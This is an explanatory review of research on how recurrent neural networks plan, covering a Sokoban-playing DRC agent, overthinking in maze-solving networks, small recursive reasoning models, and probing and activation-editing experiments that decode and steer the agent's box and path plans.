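Given enough time and memory, a conventional tree search will solve any solvable Sokoban level, because it keeps a growing record of the positions it has tried and each level has finitely many. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, a DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of evaluation. A tree search that used a DRC(1,1) to decide which moves to try first took ten hours but solved 94%. The DRC's gains from extra time may level off so soon partly because it has to fit all its intermediate results into a fixed-size hidden state.

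### Overthinking

Several research groups have trained networks to run for longer on harder problems. They use supervised learning, in which the training algorithm reduces the difference between the network's output and the puzzle's known solution. This setting is easier than Sokoban in one important respect, because the network produces its whole answer at the end and can correct mistakes from early iterations, whereas a Sokoban agent cannot undo pushing a box into a corner.

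In the design that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, started from, an encoder $p$ turns the puzzle $x$ into a grid of numbers, a block of layers $r$ runs $m$ times, and an output head $h$ produces the answer:

$$f(x; m) = h\big(r^m(p(x))\big)$$

After training a network on small puzzles, one can increase $m$ and try larger ones. Earlier networks of this type, trained on 9 × 9 mazes, could solve 13 × 13 mazes. When they ran for much longer than in training, their answers got worse and were often completely wrong. Bansal and colleagues call this overthinking.

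They made two changes to prevent it. The first was a connection they call recall, which gives the block the original puzzle again at every iteration, so that $r$ works on both the previous result and $x$. Without recall, the network receives the puzzle only once and has to preserve it through thousands of noisy updates. For the second change, in training, they ran the network for a random number of iterations, treated the result as a new starting point, and trained the network to reach the solution after another random number of iterations. This keeps the network from tying a particular step to a particular iteration, such as the fifth, and teaches it to improve partial solutions that already contain errors.

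Both changes mattered, though not equally on every task. After training on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Networks with recall but ordinary training solved 83%, and networks without recall failed. The best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. The examples of that size took 2,000 iterations.

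Another task was computing running parities, where each output bit states whether the number of ones so far is odd. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the answer is 1, 1, 0, 1. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved over 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations. Networks with recall alone reached the same accuracy but needed about twice as many iterations. On chess puzzles slightly harder than the training set, the two changes together added only about 4% in accuracy, but they kept accuracy steady, while the other networks' accuracy dropped sharply after about 70 iterations.

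Recall also let a network recover from interference. Bansal and colleagues ran one on maze B for 50 iterations, then switched the input to maze A without resetting the network's internal state. It moved away from the solution to B and solved A. When they replaced the internal state with zeros, the network rebuilt the solution from the input.

The DRC has an equivalent of recall, because every layer receives the encoded board at every tick. This may be why its performance declines only slightly at 16 thinking steps instead of collapsing. But it never had the special training. Although its episodes contain hundreds of ticks, the board keeps changing, and nothing directly rewards it for keeping a good answer while the board stays the same for a long time. The level it solves with 16 steps but fails with 32 looks like a mild case of overthinking.

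Training a network to be quick may also limit what it can do with more time. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalised running time by putting more weight on errors at later iterations during training. These networks solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but no 59 × 59 mazes. The step penalty and discount in the DRC's training also favour speed, but the two set-ups differ too much to conclude that this causes the DRC's zig-zag failures.

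### Harder in a different way

Mazes can become harder without becoming larger. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the best maze network from Bansal's team while varying features of the mazes other than size. The training mazes had no loops, and the starting square always had exactly one open neighbour. On mazes that kept to these rules, the network solved all 100 tested at each size from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99 when run for 3,000 iterations.

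Then they allowed the starting square to have several open neighbours. Accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes, the size used in training, fell from 100% to 72%, and more iterations did not restore it. When they added loops, accuracy also dropped quickly, and the outputs stopped changing after 30 iterations. A second network, trained by a different team to settle on a stable answer, still solved 94% of mazes after the change to the starting square, but did about as badly as the first on mazes with loops.

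Knutson and colleagues think the first network had learned something close to dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks any square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the end. Each round shortens every dead end by one square. In a maze without loops, only the route from start to end eventually remains. A larger maze has longer dead ends and needs more rounds, which explains why extra iterations help there. Squares on a loop have at least two open neighbours, so extra rounds never remove them.

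The network's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes, including mazes with loops. But the network often failed when the start had several neighbours, which dead-end filling handles correctly, so it had learned only an approximation of the method. Retraining on data that included even a small fraction of mazes with loops greatly improved accuracy on such mazes, but it did not make the networks better at extending to larger mazes.

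A gain from extra time does not prove that the DRC has learned a general method. More iterations let a network carry its procedure further, but they cannot add a step that the procedure lacks. If the DRC has learned to handle long routes but not a certain way boxes block each other, extra time will help only with the routes.

Nor does a network have to come to rest before its answer is reliable. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that their networks succeed because the internal state converges to a fixed point, where further iterations change nothing. Knutson and colleagues followed the state $u_j$ from iteration 3,001 to 3,400 and measured the change between iterations:

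$$r_j = \lVert u_{j+1} - u_j \rVert$$

On some mazes the network's state never settled. It jumped back and forth between two points, or between two loops, while the output remained a correct solution. An observer who waits for the activations to stop changing could therefore wait forever, even though the network has already solved the maze.

### Small recursive reasoning models

In 2025 this line of work attracted wider attention through two small networks that solve puzzles by repeated computation. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network of the same name, HRM for short, and tested it on Sudoku, on finding the shortest path in 30 × 30 mazes, and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. HRM has 27 million parameters and two modules that run at different speeds. The low-level state $z_L$ changes several times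 for each change of the high-level state $z_H$:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\, z_H + x) \ \text{ repeated } T \text{ times, then } \ z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\, z_L)$$

The input $x$ enters at every low-level update, much as in the recall design. A group of these cycles makes up one reasoning step. After each step, another part of the network determines whether to stop, up to a limit of 16 steps. HRM can therefore control how long it computes, which the DRC can't do directly.

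In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two-speed hierarchy of modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model. It generalised better than HRM and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, higher than most large language models at the time. This makes it hard to argue that the hierarchy is necessary for good results. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise reports that later analyses attribute HRM's gains mostly to recurrence. However, comparing two recursive designs does not measure how much each additional iteration contributes.

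Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) with four other networks of broadly similar size on very difficult Sudoku puzzles, counting how many of the 81 cells were wrong after each of 16 steps. HRM and two simpler recurrent transformers kept improving. A transformer that makes only one pass stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. So did a GRU, a recurrent network that reads the puzzle cell by cell and does not revisit its solution. Like that of the fully connected LSTM in the Sokoban test, the GRU's result shows that recurrence helps only if the network uses it to rework the same problem.

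One of the plain recurrent transformers solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, which again suggests that the hierarchy contributes little. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Rodrigues and Kang used the published HRM but trained the other networks themselves. They also froze HRM's high-level state after a chosen step. Freezing it at the start lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, but freezing it by the eighth step made little difference. Most of the useful revision of that state was finished by the halfway point of the available time.

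On the mazes, HRM's answer largely settled after the first update, even though each maze had 900 squares. The maze network of Bansal's team needed more iterations as mazes grew, probably because its convolutional layers pass information only between nearby squares, while HRM's transformer layers can connect any two squares directly. The number of iterations a network can use therefore depends on how much it computes in each one, and extra time that one network needs may not help another on the same puzzle.

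## Does the network hold a plan while it thinks?

Extra ticks help the DRC solve more Sokoban levels, but the solve rate doesn't show what the network computes during them. If the network uses the ticks to work out routes for the boxes, an observer with access to the hidden state should be able to read those routes, watch them improve from tick to tick, and redirect the agent by editing them. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. tried all three on separately trained DRC(3,3) networks. Bush et al.'s network trained for 250 million environment steps, an eighth as many as Taufeeque et al.'s, and solves 97.3% of the unfiltered test levels.

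### Two labels for each square

Before training a probe, researchers have to decide what it should predict. Bush and colleagues guessed that a network playing Sokoban would store its plan square by square, because what happens on a square depends only on the squares around it. They gave every square two labels:

- The agent label is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
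- The box label is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label is up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means the event won't happen again before the level ends. In the example below, the agent (A) pushes a box (B) right twice, walks around underneath it and pushes it up onto the target (T). The agent's arrows show which way it is moving as it steps onto the square, so arriving from the left gives a right arrow. A dot in the label columns means never.

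| Row | Board | Box labels | Agent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | `· · · T` | `· · · ·` | `· · · ·` |
| Middle | `A B · ·` | `· → → ↑` | `· → → ↑` |
| Bottom | `· · · ·` | `· · · ·` | `· · ↓ →` |

The box labels trace the box's route: right, right, up. The agent labels add the two squares the agent crosses to get underneath the box. The researchers can fill in the labels only once the level is over, because they depend on what the agent does later. The labels also change as the agent moves. After the first push, the square where the box started switches to "never" for both labels, since the agent won't use it again.

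The labels record where things will move but not when. With four boxes on the board, even a complete and correct set of labels may not show which box the agent will push first, and the order can determine whether a level is solvable. Bush and colleagues therefore checked whether the network stores an ordered list of moves. They trained larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to read a whole layer and predict the agent's move one, two and up to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than similar ones that read the raw board. A linear probe could miss a list stored in a more complicated form, but the representation they found looks more like a map with arrows than a list of moves.

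A probe may fail because the researchers chose a label that doesn't suit the game. When the same team trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and ghosts, they found little sign of the agent label. A version of the label limited to the next 16 steps worked better, but they suspect that even this only correlates with what the network represents.

### Could the probe be doing the planning?

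The main probes Bush's team used are very small. A 1x1 probe reads the 32 memory values that one layer keeps for one square, scores each of the five possible labels, and picks the label with the highest score. It has 5 × 32 = 160 weights and uses the same ones for every square. A 3x3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. The team trained both kinds on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

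Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting it. The researchers instead used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. A probe that always predicts "never" gets about 0.2. The table shows averages of the separate scores in the paper's appendix, with the range over the three layers for probes on the network.

| What the probe reads | Agent label | Box label |
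|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Network, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

A 1x1 probe only adds up 32 weighted numbers from a single square, so it can't trace a corridor or work out a route by itself. If it correctly predicts that a box will move up out of that square in twenty moves, the network must already have brought the relevant information to that square.

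The raw-board baseline supports this, although the one-square version is too weak to prove much. Its only input is what the square contains, such as a wall, a box or a target, so almost any network that mixes information between squares would beat it. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer. With the larger patch, the baseline scores about twice as high, while the probes on the network gain much less. The same pattern appears with patches of up to 7 × 7 squares, which suggests that the network stores information about a square at that square.

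An untrained network also mixes information between squares, so a useful further control would be to train a probe on a DRC with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did with a chess network. Bush and colleagues came close to this by training new probes on early versions of their network. The architecture and probe size stayed the same, but the scores rose as the network trained, mostly early on, so the architecture alone doesn't explain them. The comparison is imperfect because the labels also change as the agent learns to play differently.

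### The plan over fifteen ticks

Applying a probe to every square gives the decoded plan, a full map of predicted routes. To see how the plan develops, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded the plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plan's macro F1 rose over the ticks for both labels and in all three layers. The probe's 160 weights were the same at every tick, so the improvement must come from the network's activations.

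Taufeeque and colleagues found the same with their own probes. Over the thinking steps, the chains of arrows starting at the boxes got longer, more squares had a predicted move, and the predictions became more accurate. They left the first five steps of each episode out of the probes' training data because the plan was still forming, so the early scores may be low partly because the probes weren't trained on activations from those steps. Bush's team trained its probes on whole episodes, so this explanation is less likely for their result.

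The score measures how well the decoded plan agrees with what the agent later does, not how good the plan is. If the network settled early on a fatal push and then made it, the score would be high too. The researchers' tests on a DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times per environment step, show how much agreement and plan quality can differ. Its score also rose over the 45 ticks of five thinking steps, but the extra time let it solve only another 0.8% of medium levels.

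In levels that Bush and colleagues designed by hand, the decoded plan and whether the agent solves the level change together. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The obvious first move is to push the near box onto its target, but this permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was fourteen. In five examples with the longest corridor, the plan decoded after three ticks, when the agent would normally make its first move, included the push that blocks the corridor. Later in the thinking time, the decoded plan changed to one that pushes the box out of the way, and the agent then solved the level.

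A blog post about the experiments, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, argues that the improvement over ticks is evidence against the network simply recalling moves that had worked before, since extra time would not necessarily make a recalled plan more accurate. This argument has a gap. Each layer passes most information only one square further, so even recalled fragments of routes might need several ticks to reach the squares they concern.

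The improvement with time appears early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a version of the network after every million steps of training, up to 50 million, and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each version failed without thinking steps but solved with five. Versions with higher probe scores gained more levels, as did versions whose decoded plan improved more between the first and fifteenth ticks. The count leaves out levels that the network solved only without thinking steps, so it overstates the net benefit. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is fairly weak evidence that the network uses the decoded plan, and editing the plan is a much better test.

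### Steering the agent down the longer route

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to produce 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter route.

To send it the longer way, the researchers used the probe's own weights. Each label $k$ has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, and adding this list to the memory values $g$ at a square makes the probe more likely to read that label there:

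$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" to every square of the short route, at every step. They also added the weights for the right direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights scaled to a similar size. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over five sets of weights.

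| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe weights did far better in most cases, so the network's choice of route depends on what the probes read. The random weights still worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets. Each level offers only two sensible routes, so almost any disturbance along the short one might sometimes send the agent down the other. Editing only the long route lowered success rates, and they fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route, so much of the control over the agent's path came from blocking squares on the short route.

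Another experiment replaced thinking time with edits to the plan. Of 200 levels with a corridor that the agent can block, the network solved none without thinking steps and the great majority with them. The researchers then gave it no thinking steps but edited in part of the missing plan, such as an arrow for the agent's step into the corridor. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. Adding part of the plan had much the same effect as extra thinking steps, which links the decoded plan to the benefit of those steps more directly than the correlations from training do.

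### Single edits on hard levels

Levels designed around two clear options are an easy test. Taufeeque and colleagues used the hard Boxoban levels and edited single moves at whatever point the agent had reached. Their probes read all three layers together. The box-direction probe predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, though this figure doesn't account for predicted moves that never happen.

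Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the method of editing. Their minimal edit adds just enough of the probe's weights $p$ to the activations $h$ to bring the probe's score up to a chosen level $\alpha$. Adding a fixed list of weights, by contrast, raises the score by the same amount everywhere, which may be too little on one square and too much on another. The minimal edit is the shortest change that reaches $\alpha$, because any movement at right angles to $p$ alters the activations without raising the score. For example, if $p = (3, -1)$ and $h = (-3, 2)$, the score is −11. Adding $p$ once would raise it only to −1, so the minimal edit adds $p$ 2.2 times to reach $\alpha = 11$. For the direction probes, they also set the scores of the other four labels to zero. They tried different values of $\alpha$ and kept the one that worked best, since weak edits have no effect and very strong ones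 make the agent act at random.

| What the probe predicts | F1 (out of 100) | Agent steered as intended, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will receive a box next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

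The average counts every attempted edit. If the agent is about to push a box right, the researchers try up, down and left, and record each result. Edits to the box's direction seemed to fail when the new push would obviously have ruined the level, for example by moving a box against a wall it later had to leave. The best-case measure allows for this by counting a position as a success if at least one of the three alternatives works without causing such a deadlock.

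Three attempts will produce more successes than one even if deadlocks play no part. If each edit worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of the three would work in 87% of positions, slightly more than the reported 82.5%. For the agent's direction, the same calculation gives 20%, almost exactly the reported figure. The best-case figures therefore give no evidence that deadlocks explain the failures, though deadlocks may well explain some of them.

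The 49.3% is still good evidence that the network uses the box directions. The edits for the next box and next target were about equally strong, judging by their values of $\alpha$, but they steered the agent only about one time in twenty. So a large disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the effect of the box edits.

### Why the agent's own route is hard to change

Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's path in up to 98.8% of attempts, while Taufeeque and colleagues did so in 7.1%, probably mainly because their tests differed. Bush and colleagues used levels where both paths led to a solution, and they kept blocking the shorter path throughout the level. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the activations for the square where the agent stood, so the activations for all the other squares still described the original route. The alternatives on their levels were also often bad.

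A small experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues fits this explanation. They built a level where the agent can reach a box by two equally good paths. Without edits, the agent took three steps to the right, then turned back and went left. When they edited the agent's direction on the first step, it followed the chosen path all the way. On a level with many possible routes, the same kind of edit had less influence, and edits to the box's direction worked better. They conclude that the network prioritizes the box directions and uses the agent's directions when the box directions leave the choice open. That would make sense in Sokoban, where a box's route largely determines where the agent has to walk.

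The choice of label may also have contributed. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the direction in which the agent leaves a square, while Bush and colleagues predicted how it arrives. When Bush and colleagues compared the two labels using 1x1 probes, the arrival label was moderately easier to decode. The later edits to single channels also showed that the low success rate was partly due to the probe.

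A high probe score is a poor guide to what drives the agent's actions. The probe for the next box has a higher F1 than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits based on it have even less effect. One possible reason is that the next box can often be inferred from the routes. If the network's record of the next box is only a by-product of the routes, editing that record would not change them.

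Edits to the network's plan don't always work best in the layer where a probe decodes it most accurately. Bush's team could decode box directions best from layer 2, but edits redirected boxes more often when made in layer 3. In the levels with a corridor, box edits in layer 2 worked no better than random ones. In a DRC(9,1), box edits worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. The researchers suggest that the network represents its box routes in several layers but revises them in only one.

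They also edited a ResNet that had learned Sokoban by the same method. Taufeeque and colleagues had only probed this network. Edits to its first layer were very successful at changing both the agent's path and the box's route, even though probes were more accurate in later layers. These results are preliminary, but they are direct evidence that a feed-forward network can also act on routes represented in its activations.

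### Plans that do not last

On a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box-direction probe to impose a detour for the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the network computed a shorter route and the agent took it. They report that this happens in most cases when the imposed plan is poor.

The network keeps revising its routes as it thinks, rather than storing a finished plan and carrying it out. It receives the board again at every tick and can correct a bad plan until the agent makes an irreversible push. This limits what an observer can learn from a plan read early. In one level, the probe at first showed the fourth box going down and then right, a plausible route that the agent never used. That reading may have accurately described the hidden state at that moment, even though it did not match what the agent went on to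 do.

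## How does the network build and revise its plan?

A probe can detect that the network has revised its route, but not how. That explanation has to come from the weights, which turn the activations of one tick into those of the next. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of this process in the DRC(3,3) from the 2024 paper. The work appeared at a conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

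The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand, guessed what each one tracks, and tested the guesses by editing activations and weights. Several standard tools, including sparse autoencoders (which are meant to split activations into readable parts), did not work well on this network.

### Path channels

The DRC has a fixed amount of memory per square, so it spreads a route over the board rather than storing it as a list that grows with the route's length. A path channel marks a future move in a particular direction by activating at the square where the move starts. If a box will go right, right and then up, a "right" channel is active at the first two squares and an "up" channel at the third.

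| Group | Channels | What the activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | direction in which the agent will leave a square |
| Combined path | 29 | future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, agent's square | 4 | the agent's next move, at its own position |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | the same move, repeated on every square |
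| Entity | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Most channels are offset from the board by about a square, and some mark a move with a strongly negative value, so the researchers had to correct for both to make the maps readable.

To check the labels, researchers predicted each channel's activations from the board and the moves that followed. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% from the board alone. For agent-movement channels, the figures were 51% and 13%. Future moves therefore account for much of these channels' activations. The unlabelled channels reached 40%, compared with 16% from the board alone, so they also seem to follow future moves to some extent, though nobody has worked out how.

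### Two boxes, one square

When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network needs to store more than one direction for that square. It does this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term. Given one square where a move will happen and one where it won't, the channels together rank the first higher more than 95% of the time.

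Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another down from the same square. At that square, the short-term "right" channel is active, and a long-term "down" channel stores the later push. The long-term channel keeps sending its signal to the short-term "down" channel, but the "right" channel holds the gate between them closed. After the first push, the "right" activation disappears, the gate opens, and the signal activates the short-term "down" channel.

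The "right" activation disappears because the board has changed. At the first tick after a move, the encoder detects the agent and the box in their new positions and adds a value of the opposite sign to the activation for the move the agent just made. This removes each step of the route from the hidden state after the agent takes it.

### Laying out a route

The encoder starts the route. In a "right" channel, its kernels activate a few squares to the right of a box, where the box could go, and a few to the left of a target, where a box could come from. The hidden state therefore contains short fragments of the route at both ends almost from the beginning.

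Kernels between the path channels then lengthen these fragments. For a corridor that runs from left to right, a simplified version of the update is

$$r_{\text{new}}(x) = a\,r(x-1) + b\,r(x+1) + m(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the activation of the "right" channel at square $x$. The forward weight $a$ extends a fragment away from the box. It matches a rule of the game: a box pushed right from one square ends up on the next square to the right, from where the agent can push it again. The backward weight $b$ extends the target's fragment towards the box. The term $m(x)$ stands for what the encoder and the entity channels add.

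Other kernels carry activation from one direction's channel to another's, for instance from "down" to "right", which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller than those of the kernels that extend a route straight, so a route normally continues straight and turns where it can't go further.

The extension weights alone would extend a route past its target or into a wall. The term $m(x)$ prevents this because it is negative at those places. In one "right" channel, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the extension kernels spread activation onto the squares of the box and the target, and that negative contributions from the encoder and the target channels cancelled it.

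This description simplifies the weights. The expected pattern is clear in the average over many kernels, but most individual kernels that connect "down" channels don't show it.

### Backing out of a dead end

The weights that extend a route can also erase it. For example, if $a = b = 0.6$ and a route has an activation of 1 on several squares in a row before a wall with an activation of −2, the last square before the wall becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.6. In the next round, this negative value lowers the activation of the square before it, and so on back along the route.

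The negative value at the wall comes from the output gate. A layer multiplies its memory by this gate to get its output. In this network the gate can be negative, and it is negative on wall squares, so a route that extends onto a wall comes out with the opposite sign.

The researchers followed this process on a 20 × 20 level. The fragment growing backwards from the target reached a fork, D1, where it could continue straight or turn. The straight kernels are stronger, so it continued to a wall at D2, turned there, and ran into another wall at D3. Negative activation then spread from D3 back towards D2 and weakened the choice to go straight at D1. The plan switched to the other branch, which joined the fragment coming from the box. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows the route stuck at the wall in one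 picture and corrected in another, twelve ticks (four environment steps) later.

When they forced the activations near D3 to be positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to connect the two fragments straight through the wall. They then repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels where part of a route had lost more than half its activation in one step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Forcing the neighbour's activation to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative activation in short-term channels, such as competition between directions. Because they selected only cases where this loss had already occurred, the percentages measure how often the neighbouring square was responsible, not how often the network abandons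 bad routes in general.

A simpler version of this mechanism appeared earlier in the same line of research. The blog post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes work from 2023 at FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the Sokoban papers. Its author trained a maze network of the kind Bansal and colleagues designed and plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze. The author concluded from the plots that the network fills dead ends, with negative values spreading from the dead ends and positive values from the start and the goal. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the DRC because it rests on pictures of the output. The maze network could mark every dead end immediately, whereas the DRC had to run a route into a wall on the 20 × 20 level before it could reject that route.

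### Two equally good routes

Sometimes neither route is a dead end. In one of the levels that Taufeeque and colleagues built, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down, and both ways are equally good. If both stayed in the hidden state, the square under the box would hold two contradictory arrows. Counting ticks from the start of the level, the conflict develops as follows:

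| Tick | State of the plan |
|---|---|
| 2 | Both routes are already visible because of the encoder. "Down" and "right" are about equally active under the box. |
| 2 to 8 | The kernels extend both routes straight ahead and around their corners, until they reach the target or an obstacle. |
| 6 | "Down" has won at the box's square. |

The routes compete because each short-term direction channel inhibits the others at the same square. Whichever is stronger weakens its rivals, which then inhibit it less, so a small lead grows. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. A toy version, with $d$ for "down" and $r$ for "right", is

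$$d_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\ 1.2\,d - 0.5\,r), \qquad r_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\ 1.1\,r - 0.5\,d)$$

If "down" and "right" both start at 1, they fall to 0.70 and 0.60, then 0.54 and 0.31, then 0.49 and 0.07. After the fourth round, "right" is at zero and "down" has begun to recover. "Down" wins the tie only because it reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does. The real network's weights also favour "down" in this way. This preference has nothing to do with this level, and it does no harm here because both routes are equally good.

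When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network could no longer select one. The same happens in the toy version without its −0.5 terms, because both values then grow.

Long-term channels don't take part in this competition. If they did, one box's push now could erase the arrow for another box's push in thirty steps.

The agent makes its first move after the third tick, so in this example it moves once before the network settles the box's direction. This does no harm if the box is still some distance away, but a thinking step at the start would have let the network settle the direction first.

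### Why short routes usually win

In levels with one short and one long route, the same competition normally favours the short one because its two fragments meet sooner. If each fragment grows by one square per round, a 7-square route is complete after four rounds and a 13-square route after seven. The short route therefore becomes strong enough to suppress the long one before the long one is complete.

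The network seems to prefer short routes because it finishes them first, rather than because of their length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two partial routes into the starting hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route lacked its last two squares, the network completed both and kept the longer one, which reached the target with higher activation because of the strong straight-extension kernels. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one lacked two, the network kept the short one.

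The test used a single level and a hidden state that the network would be unlikely to reach by itself, but it is direct evidence that a route's activation doesn't reflect its total length. On ordinary levels, a mechanism that favours whichever route connects first keeps the step penalty low without measuring length.

### From a route to a move

To turn a box's route into moves for the agent, the network copies the route into the agent-movement channels and shifts it by one square, because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. To push a box down, for example, the agent must be on the square above. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which fill in the agent's path to the box.

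Four more channels, one for each direction, mark the part of this route that starts at the agent's square. By the second tick of an environment step, the channel for the next move is strongly active at that square. The network then takes the maximum of each channel over the whole board and copies it to every square, and the output head reads the move from these pooled channels. Pooling loses the location of a signal, but selecting the move requires only the direction.

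### Erasing and editing the channels

Erasing what the path channels have stored lowers the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. The researchers erased each group of channels by replacing its stored activations with those of a copy of the network that had started from an empty hidden state and seen only the previous board. The edited channels could still hold anything the network can compute within one environment step, but nothing older.

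Part of the gap could come from the number of channels, since there are 59 path channels and only 37 others. The researchers therefore also erased a random set of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. This suggests that the plan is mostly in the path channels. But the 10.5% drop from erasing the other channels is not negligible, and more than half of those channels have no label.

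A similar test showed that the ConvLSTM carries most of its plan from step to step in its output values $h$, which each layer reads again at the next tick. An LSTM is designed to remember through its memory values $c$, but replacing these with their average at the start of every step reduced the network's solve rate by only about 21%. Replacing $h$ in the same way left the network unable to solve any level.

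The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different move, using 10,000 moments from its games:

| Channels edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next action, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The near-perfect scores at the top confirm the labels but provide little evidence about planning, because the output head reads the move almost directly from those channels. The 86.3% for box-movement channels is more informative, since the effect of the edit has to pass through the later stages before it reaches the agent. Much of the lower score for agent-movement channels is probably because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude the moments when it was pushing one.

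### Routes that fade

The network can fail on large boards even with unlimited time. It solves the level with the forks D1 to D3 at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. On the 40 × 40 version, it failed because the route's activation weakened as the route grew longer and died out after 10 to 15 squares. Training on 10 × 10 boards never required the network to sustain activation over a longer stretch.

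Suppose each square passes on 85% of its activation to the next. Then 9% is left after 15 squares, and less than 0.2% after 40. Extra ticks don't help, because the signal is too weak to extend further. But if all the weights involved were 1.2 times as large, each square would pass on 102%, and the route could cross the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried this by multiplying the kernels that read the hidden state by 1.2. Without further training, the network solved the 40 × 40 level and zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25, where its previous limit was 15 × 15. The published paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but this is probably a mistake. The appendix gives 1.2 and reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop that the network could not undo, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. In the example above, a factor of 1.4 would make each square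 pass on 119%, so a wrong route would keep strengthening itself, which may be why the negative signals could no longer erase it.

The success at 1.2 is strong evidence that fading causes these failures. It is less specific to the extension kernels, because the edit also strengthened every other kernel that reads the hidden state. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

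### What the extra ticks are for

On the 20 × 20 level, the fragments had already grown to 7–10 squares by the fourth tick. (The researchers write "four steps", but the picture's caption dates it to the start of the second environment step, so they probably mean ticks.) At that speed, a simple route on a 10 × 10 board needs only a few ticks. Correcting a mistake takes much longer; the two pictures of the dead end are twelve ticks apart. An agent that acts after three ticks may therefore follow a route that the network would have abandoned a few ticks later. Thinking steps give the network time to finish the correction before the agent makes a push that it can't undo.

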